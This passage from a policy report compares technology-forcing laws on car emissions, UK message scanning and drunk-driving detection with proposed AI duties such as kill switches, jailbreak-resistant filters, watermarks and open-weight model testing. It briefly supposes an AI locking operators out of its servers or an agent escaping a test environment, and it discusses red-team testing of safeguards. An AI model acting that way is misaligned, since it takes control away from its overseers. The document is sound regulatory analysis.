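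Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973. But his decision, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set interim national limits at about half the 1974 levels, which manufacturers could meet on most models without a converter. He set stricter limits for California, where he expected every new passenger car to need one. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce the device before they had to fit it everywhere.

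More delays followed. In June 1975 the president asked Congress to keep the existing standards from 1977 until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Congress eventually moved the original limits to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. The limits took effect five or six years later than the law first required, but the law still got the technology into ordinary cars. Nobody can know how quickly that would have happened without the law, though the industry's record before 1970 suggests it would have taken longer.

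#### Infeasibility in the Supreme Court

Another part of the Act required states to write plans for cleaner air. Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired power plants around St. Louis, argued that complying with Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide had become impossible. In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA could not reject a state's plan for being economically or technologically infeasible. Congress had given states three years to meet the health standards, even if that looked impossible, and had accepted that some plants might have to close.

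The company still had other ways to raise the problem. It could ask Missouri for a variance (a temporary exemption), and it had already received several. A governor could ask the EPA to extend the three-year deadline by up to two years or to postpone a particular compliance date by one year. When the EPA ordered a plant to comply, it could also give the plant a reasonable time to do so. The court did not decide whether a company could plead impossibility if the government prosecuted it.

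A particular plant could therefore get more time if compliance was infeasible, while the standard stayed the same for everyone else. A feasibility clause like the one in California's SB 1000 instead limits the duty itself and has no end date.

### Scanning private messages in the United Kingdom

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content on online services. If the communications regulator, Ofcom, considers it necessary and proportionate, it can order a company to use accredited technology to find and remove such content. It can also order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain suitable technology. This second kind of order is technology-forcing, though it requires the company only to try. Both kinds can cover private messages when they concern CSEA content, but only public posts when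 they concern terrorism content, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026).

The power conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company carrying the message cannot examine it on its own servers, so it would have to weaken the encryption or use client-side scanning, which checks the message on someone's phone before encryption or after decryption. A common method is hash matching, which compares a short code calculated from each picture with codes for known abuse images.

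WhatsApp, Signal and Threema warned that technology companies would have to leave the UK if the law made them weaken encryption, according to Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*. The government responded by requiring Ofcom to obtain a report from a technical expert before issuing an order. Critics considered this inadequate because Ofcom could still issue the order whatever the report said.

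#### What the government promised

The House of Lords gave the bill its third reading on 6 September 2023, according to Bernard's *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* (2023). Lord Parkinson, the minister handling it there, said that Ofcom could issue an order "only where technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited as accurate enough. If no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not require it.

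Only the second of these conditions is in the Act. Ofcom says in its guidance that it will consider whether an order is technically feasible for the company, but acknowledges that the Act does not require this. Ofcom must take its guidance into account when it uses the power, but it can revise the guidance.

Accreditation does not settle the encryption dispute. Ofcom says it will assess the risks of using a tool on an encrypted service when it considers an order, not when it accredits the tool. A program could therefore be accredited for recognising abuse images accurately even if nobody had found a way to use it on WhatsApp without weakening users' privacy. The two sides also mean different things by "feasible". Software can examine a picture on a phone, but the messaging companies want to know whether it can do so while keeping the protection that encryption is supposed to provide.

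#### Where the power stands

Ofcom cannot accredit anything until the Secretary of State approves and publishes minimum standards of accuracy. Section 121 came into force in January 2024, but Ofcom did not send its advice on those standards until 8 May 2026. On the same day, it published its guidance on using the power. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, lists the standards as under deliberation from that date.

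Ofcom recommended an audit, based on general principles, of evidence from each tool's developer. It decided against independently testing competing tools on the same material. This makes the standards flexible enough for different kinds of tools, but the tools' error rates are harder to compare.

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced separate rules for online services. Large platforms would have to detect even previously unseen abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom also said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices.

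These rules give little indication of how Ofcom will use section 121. They are part of its codes of practice, and the Act already forbids Ofcom to recommend scanning private content in those codes. An order under section 121 can cover private messages, and the company must make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work. It is still unclear whether those changes could include adding a scanner to a messaging app, as opposed to the phone itself.

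### Stopping drunk drivers

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a safety standard requiring new passenger cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Cars may detect impairment by monitoring how the person drives, measuring blood alcohol, or both. The detection must be passive, so drivers would not have to blow into a tube, as people with court-ordered ignition locks do.

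The department missed the deadline in November 2024. In January of that year, its road safety agency had published only an advance notice, which asks for information before the agency proposes a rule. The Act allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the ordinary legal requirements for vehicle safety rules, which include being practicable and objective. The department must explain the delay to Congress every year. Carmakers do not have to install anything until two to three years after the department issues a final rule.

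Much of the difficulty comes from checking every driver. If sober people made 500 million car journeys a day and the system wrongly stopped 0.1% of them, it would strand drivers 500,000 times a day, including some on their way to hospital or trying to leave a dangerous place. By contrast, a catalytic converter that falls slightly short of its standard lets out a little more pollution but doesn't stop the car from starting.

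### How the cases compare with AI mandates

| | Car emissions | Child abuse material in messages | Drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile in a set test | Accuracy standards that a minister must publish | Blood alcohol is measurable; impaired driving is harder to define |
| Control over the product | Carmakers until sale, with help from oil companies | The company runs the service but cannot read encrypted messages | Carmakers until sale, then owners |
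| Adversary who adapts | None in the chemistry, though a manufacturer may cheat | Offenders who alter files or change services | Drivers who trick or disable the sensor |
| Lawful way to extend the deadline | One-year suspension, with interim limits | No fixed deadline; Ofcom sets a reasonable period in each order | Up to three more years, with annual reports |

What happens when officials do nothing may matter as much as any of these. The limits on car exhaust applied automatically unless the EPA suspended them, so delay by the agency put pressure on manufacturers. Under section 121 and section 24220, companies have no new duty until officials finish their own work, so they lose nothing from delay.

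Labelling pictures is the AI duty most like the emission limits. A regulator can specify a set of ordinary edits and measure how many marks survive them, and the provider controls the picture while its system is making it. A law could also force improvement, because in Google's tests its own watermark survived ordinary editing much more often than rival systems did. Providers need online platforms to preserve their metadata and show it to users, just as carmakers needed lead-free petrol.

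The ability to stop a hosted model is even easier to measure and control, but providers already have it, so a law would require technology that already exists.

The comparison is much weaker for blocking and removal, because people who want forbidden output from a model look for new jailbreaks, whereas carbon monoxide does not adapt to a converter. In this respect filters are more like the tools covered by section 121. The UK's National Crime Agency told Ofcom that those tools would have to adapt as offenders change their methods, so a single test before approval would not be enough.

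A car owner who removes a catalytic converter makes one car dirtier, but someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can share copies of the altered model with thousands of people. The harm from a single failure also differs. Air quality depends on total emissions, so the Clean Air Act could do a great deal of good even if some cars failed to meet its standards. If a safeguard against helping people build biological weapons prevented thousands of attempts, one failure could still be disastrous.

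Congress was also forcing a technology that engineers already understood. By 1972 converters existed and one test car had met both limits, so engineers still had to make converters last and produce them in large numbers. Filtering narrow biological knowledge out of training data is at a somewhat similar stage, with good results in small models. Nobody has a comparable prototype for removing hacking ability from a capable model without harming its ability to program, or for a watermark that no attacker can erase. A deadline may encourage research on both, but companies have no known method to improve, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that such a watermark is possible.

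The threat of closure may be more believable for AI than it was for cars. The US government cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and most customers could switch to another model. However, the threat can only influence a company that still controls its model. Carmakers faced their deadline before each new model year, while the cars were still in their factories, but a developer that has already published its weights has no equivalent moment to comply.

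## Writing duties that can be met and checked

A company can comply with a legal duty over an AI model only if it still controls the copy in question, and a regulator can enforce the duty only if an inspector can tell whether the company has complied. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether a particular law does so depends on a few drafting choices, all of which have drawbacks.

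### Who carries the duty

The safest starting point is to place each duty on whoever has the control needed to meet it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji call this party the "intervention owner" and note that it may not be the technology's developer (*AI Kill Switches*, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026). A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building, without either needing to understand the model.

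Giving each company duties only over what it controls spares it from orders it cannot obey, but it also divides responsibility. Several companies may each control part of a service, and in an emergency each could wait for another to act. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped a test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once and more coordination. A statute could reduce the confusion by making the company that sells the service responsible for every step that another company has not agreed in writing to carry out.

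### What counts as success

An inspector can easily check whether a provider can end all output to all users within 15 minutes of an order, by timing it, but would find it hard to check whether the provider is "able to shut the model down". For a filter, the inspector can measure the share of forbidden requests that get through and the share of lawful requests that are blocked. For a safeguard against determined attackers, a law can specify how much effort the safeguard must withstand, such as 40 hours of work by expert testers or a given amount of retraining.

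Such measures help companies, which can run the test themselves before an inspector does. But companies will design their systems to pass the test. A provider could meet the 15-minute limit by refusing new requests while agents it had already started kept working, so the definition has to include running tasks.

Drills can also be too easy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. This would make a useful drill, although the article treats it as the kind of science fiction that inspires kill-switch bills. An inspector could deny staff their usual accounts and see whether they can still stop the model.

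Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants already use standardised systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. AI companies have no equivalent of a pressure gauge for detecting hazardous conditions. It is therefore easier for a law to specify how quickly a model must stop than when someone should stop it.

### A result, an effort or a disclosure

A duty to achieve a result works well for shutting down a hosted model, because the provider controls nearly everything that could go wrong. To prove a breach, the regulator only has to show that the model kept running. If the same duty applied to jailbreaks, it would treat careful and careless providers alike, and both might respond by withdrawing lawful services. A duty to make reasonable efforts allows for attackers who adapt, but a company with mediocre filters can still produce paperwork that makes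 its efforts look good. The EU's "reasonable and adequate" test for nudification safeguards combines the two duties and leaves courts to decide how to balance them.

A useful compromise is to require a company to pass a specified test. This is still a duty to achieve a result, but it is a result the company can achieve. But a company that passes has complied even if its model later causes harm, so the value of the requirement depends heavily on the quality of the test.

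California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The July 2025 version of the bill required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An honest developer can always comply with a duty like this, even if it has to disclose that it has no way to shut the model down.

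### Who decides what is feasible

The best argument against feasibility clauses is that they let companies define their own duties. Companies know the most about what is possible, and they gain by understating it. A company that invents a better watermark has to start using it, so the whole industry may find it cheaper not to invest in finding one. A company that never looks can truthfully report that it knows of no better watermark.

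The US government's 1969 lawsuit against carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls suggests that this concern is realistic. In Google's tests, its SynthID watermark survived ordinary editing much more often than any rival. A regulator who had consulted only the rivals' designers might have wrongly concluded that frequent watermark loss was unavoidable.

The best argument for feasibility clauses is that a duty nobody can meet gives companies a reason not to measure their own performance. If a law demands a permanent watermark, a provider that tests its watermarks and publishes the failures creates evidence against itself, which it could avoid by never testing. Since every provider is in breach, the regulator can choose whom to punish, and a company that takes the law seriously may stop offering the product. A feasibility clause lets a company admit what its technology cannot do while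 still requiring it to do the rest.

Both arguments are sound, but careful wording can answer much of the case against these clauses. A clause can set its benchmark at the best performance anyone has demonstrated at reasonable cost, and make the company prove why it cannot match that. In the meantime, it can require the best available alternative. Unlike the clause in California's SB 1000, it can also expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it.

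California is developing a system of independent reviewers to judge the evidence, because companies are biased, courts are slow, and regulators may lack expertise. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom signed a law in September 2026 on the certification of organisations that review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

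In November, state officials recommended going further by having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and by having companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Independent reviewers bring knowledge that a state may lack, but those who depend on AI companies for business have a reason to be lenient. Reviewers may also be scarce. The 2025 analysis of SB 53 described AI auditing as a "nascent" industry that needed time to grow before it could meet the demand for annual audits. Rasser suggests accrediting several competing evaluators, paying for the system from public funds instead of industry fees, and adding rules on conflicts of interest. But if companies can choose among competing evaluators, they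 may choose the most lenient one, so it would be safer for the regulator to assign evaluators.

### Making companies pay for harm instead

Legislators could avoid most of these questions by using strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The main advantage is that nobody in government has to know what is feasible. Suppose a better filter would cost a provider $2 million a year and prevent $5 million in harm to other people. A provider that must pay for the harm saves $3 million by installing the filter, so it has no reason to wait for a regulator to require it. Strict liability also gives the provider a reason to fund research into methods that do not exist yet, which a feasibility clause does not.

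The main problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If it considered only its own costs, it would reject a $1 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times that much expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer might not be able to pay $100 billion either.

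Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online may have no way of knowing what software made it. Few developers could afford to publish a model's weights if they had to pay for harm from every altered copy, but exempting all altered copies would free developers from responsibility for safeguards that someone can remove in an hour.

Strict liability works best for harms that are fairly frequent, limited in size and easy to trace to a hosted service. It is a poor substitute for safety duties where one failure could kill thousands of people. A law can use both, and should state that passing a required test does not exempt a company from liability for harm. Companies would then have a reason to do more than the test requires.

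### Details that officials can revise

Technical thresholds go out of date quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. The earlier model would have fallen far short of a statutory requirement that safeguards hold for one hour, while the later one would have met it easily.

Legislators can deal with this by putting the numbers in regulations or technical standards, as the AI Kill Switch Act would do through rules that officials issue every year. But officials may be late. In the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that delays in preparing standards and national arrangements made the AI Act a heavier burden on companies than expected. A statute can guard against delay by setting initial numbers that apply automatically, as the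 Clean Air Act's exhaust limits did, until officials replace them.

American legislators also have a legal reason not to delegate too much to agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs, and that Legion LegalTech relied on it in its lawsuit over Fable 5. Congress would therefore be wise to put the main duty and the limits on emergency powers in the statute, and leave only matters such as test thresholds to an agency.

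### Duties before the weights are public

A developer of an open-weight model should have to meet its main safety duties before release, while it still holds every copy. After release, an order to fix the model can affect only future downloads. But testers would have to anticipate alterations that nobody has invented yet. A long review would also delay many harmless models, and it would not bind developers in other countries.

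A short screening test could limit the burden if only models that showed a worrying level of ability went on to full testing. Rasser proposes a 30-day review before the release of any advanced model, hosted or open, and argues that it would run largely in parallel with the testing that developers already do. This is plausible for a large company but less so for a small one that does little testing. A month's delay is a small burden for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, because the developer cannot reverse the release.

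### Remedies between inaction and shutdown

A regulator that finds a failure needs options between a warning letter and a full shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that current proposals leave three things dangerously unclear: who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. In an analysis of the June order against Anthropic (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026), Rozenshtein similarly argues that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

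Rasser's July proposal deals most fully with when to act and how strongly. It has four levels:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer fixes the problem and monitors use.
- If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer keeps it available under conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs.
- If people can get past the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the government temporarily restricts the model and requires the developer to reduce the danger.
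- For an acute threat to national security, the government issues an emergency order and begins a classified review.

A new agency would run this system. It could respond to a credible and acute threat by imposing a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. It would need independent validation of the threat and a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

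Rasser argues that three days would be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because reviewers would only be checking a specific claim against test results they already held. They would have no such results for a model whose developer had never given them access. The Commerce Department's CAISI, which would supply the agency's technical staff, has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five large American developers. But it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that an adequately equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

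In June, this system would have mattered most at the start. Amazon's report might have led to a fix and closer monitoring while both models stayed online. The 30-day deadline would have mattered less, because the actual restrictions lasted 18 days. An agency could have kept both models offline for that long without issuing its written determination. A full shutdown should therefore have a shorter deadline, perhaps seven days, than a milder restriction.

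Most of these steps also require a provider with its own servers. For open-weight models, the intermediate steps would be a public warning, removal from the main download sites, and a request to cloud companies to stop running the model. The government could also warn the organisations most likely to be attacked.

Officials would have to match any step to the incident before choosing it. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A law could require every order to include written answers. In June, writing down who controlled the models would have shown officials that Amazon's cloud service also had to act.

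California may legislate on AI shutdown before Congress does. The November recommendations would require companies to develop verified plans to contain risks and shut down models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

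### One duty, rewritten

Suppose a bill states that "a provider shall ensure that its model cannot produce X", where X is working instructions for making a nerve agent. "Its model" could include copies that strangers run. "Cannot" seems to require the provider to remove the ability, even if a filter would protect the public just as well. The sentence also does not specify what kind of attacker the model must resist or how anyone would prove compliance.

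The redraft below replaces it with separate duties for hosted and open-weight models. The numbers are examples that a regulator could revise.

#### Hosted models

1. A provider that offers a model to others on computers it controls shall maintain safeguards that pass the test in paragraph 2.
2. A tester chosen by the regulator shall send the service 3,000 independent requests for X that the provider has not seen. Expert testers shall then spend 40 hours looking for a general way past the safeguards. The service passes if it never produces X, the experts find no such method, and the safeguards block no more than 0.5% of a separate set of lawful chemistry requests.
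3. Within 72 hours of learning of a way to obtain X, the provider shall block it or suspend the part of the service that allows it. The provider shall pass a new test within 30 days.
4. The regulator shall review these numbers by 1 December each year. They remain in force until the regulator replaces them.

#### Open-weight models

1. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer shall give a copy to a tester chosen by the regulator.
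2. The tester shall try to make the copy produce X by retraining it for up to 10,000 steps, at a cost of up to $100,000, and by giving it web search and relevant documents. The developer may publish the weights only if the altered copy gives no more help with X than the regulator's fixed limit allows.
3. Within seven days of learning that a published model exceeds the limit, the developer shall remove it from its own pages and notify the regulator and the main download sites. It shall not publish a new version until that version passes the test.
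4. The regulator shall review the limit and the amount of retraining every six months. They remain in force until the regulator replaces them.

A company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights would have both sets of duties. A business that runs someone else's open-weight model for its customers would count as a hosted provider and need its own filters. The original developer would not have to recall copies.

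The 40-hour requirement is demanding but probably achievable for a leading company, since outside testers spent far longer on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Smaller companies might fail to meet it and have to buy filters from larger ones, which would further concentrate the market.

The open-weight test uses a fixed limit because a comparison with the best existing open model would let the danger rise a little with each release. The regulator would still have to decide how much help is too much, and no wording can make that decision purely technical. The tester may also have less skill or money than a later attacker.

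The people who run either test need a legal exemption, because they are deliberately trying to obtain forbidden instructions. Testers could instead ask about harmless chemicals that require similar steps, much as WMDP uses questions close to dangerous knowledge. That would be safer but less realistic, because a filter trained to recognise nerve agents might not react to the substitute.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

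Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails on any one request. If the requests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without a single failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails on 0.1% of requests, its chance of passing 3,000 requests without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A safeguard with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to do so. A regulator who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit, which is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.01% for 30,000.

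Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm. If a service received 100,000 forbidden requests a year, that rate would allow up to about 100 failures. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a regulator would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Software could send that many requests, but experts could not read all the answers.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and has software reword each one 100 times. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 30 trials, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

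A company can also produce a clean result by repeating the test. In a test of 3,000 trials with no failures allowed, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing once, but about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 separate attempts. The regulator therefore needs to see every attempt, including the failed ones. A much better safeguard, with a failure rate of 0.01%, would still fail the test about 26% of the time, so the rules should allow a company that fails to retest with new requests, and set in advance how many retests it may have.

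Most importantly, the result applies only to requests like those in the test. If all 3,000 were in plain English, the test would provide no evidence about requests in code or split across several conversations. An attacker who finds a new way to disguise requests might succeed every time. The redraft therefore also includes 40 hours of attacks by experts and a deadline for correcting new failures. The experts would find some weaknesses that a fixed set of requests misses, but their work would not provide a failure rate for methods that nobody has tried.

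### Matching demands to parties and evidence

The table lists who can meet each kind of demand and what a regulator could ask them to show.

| Demand | Party able to meet it | Evidence a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a hosted model | The provider, with its cloud company | Timed, unannounced drills that include running tasks |
| Stop a copy on a customer's own system | The customer | Inspection of the machines and their activity records |
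| Leave narrow knowledge out of a new model | The developer, before training | Screening records, and tests after retraining |
| Remove a fact from a finished model | The developer, but not dependably | Retraining on related facts, then questions about withheld ones; this can disprove removal but not prove it |
| Remove a broad skill such as hacking | Nobody, dependably; a developer may reduce it | Scores for versions trained with and without the cuts |
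| Block forbidden output | The provider of a hosted model | Failure and wrongful-blocking rates on unseen requests, expert attacks, and correction times |
| Mark AI output | The provider that generates it | Share of marks that survive a set list of edits, and the rate of false matches |
| Preserve marks and show them to users | Online platforms | Results from test posts that carry known marks |
| Keep dangerous weights from the public | The developer, before release | Independent tests of a retrained copy, and a security audit |
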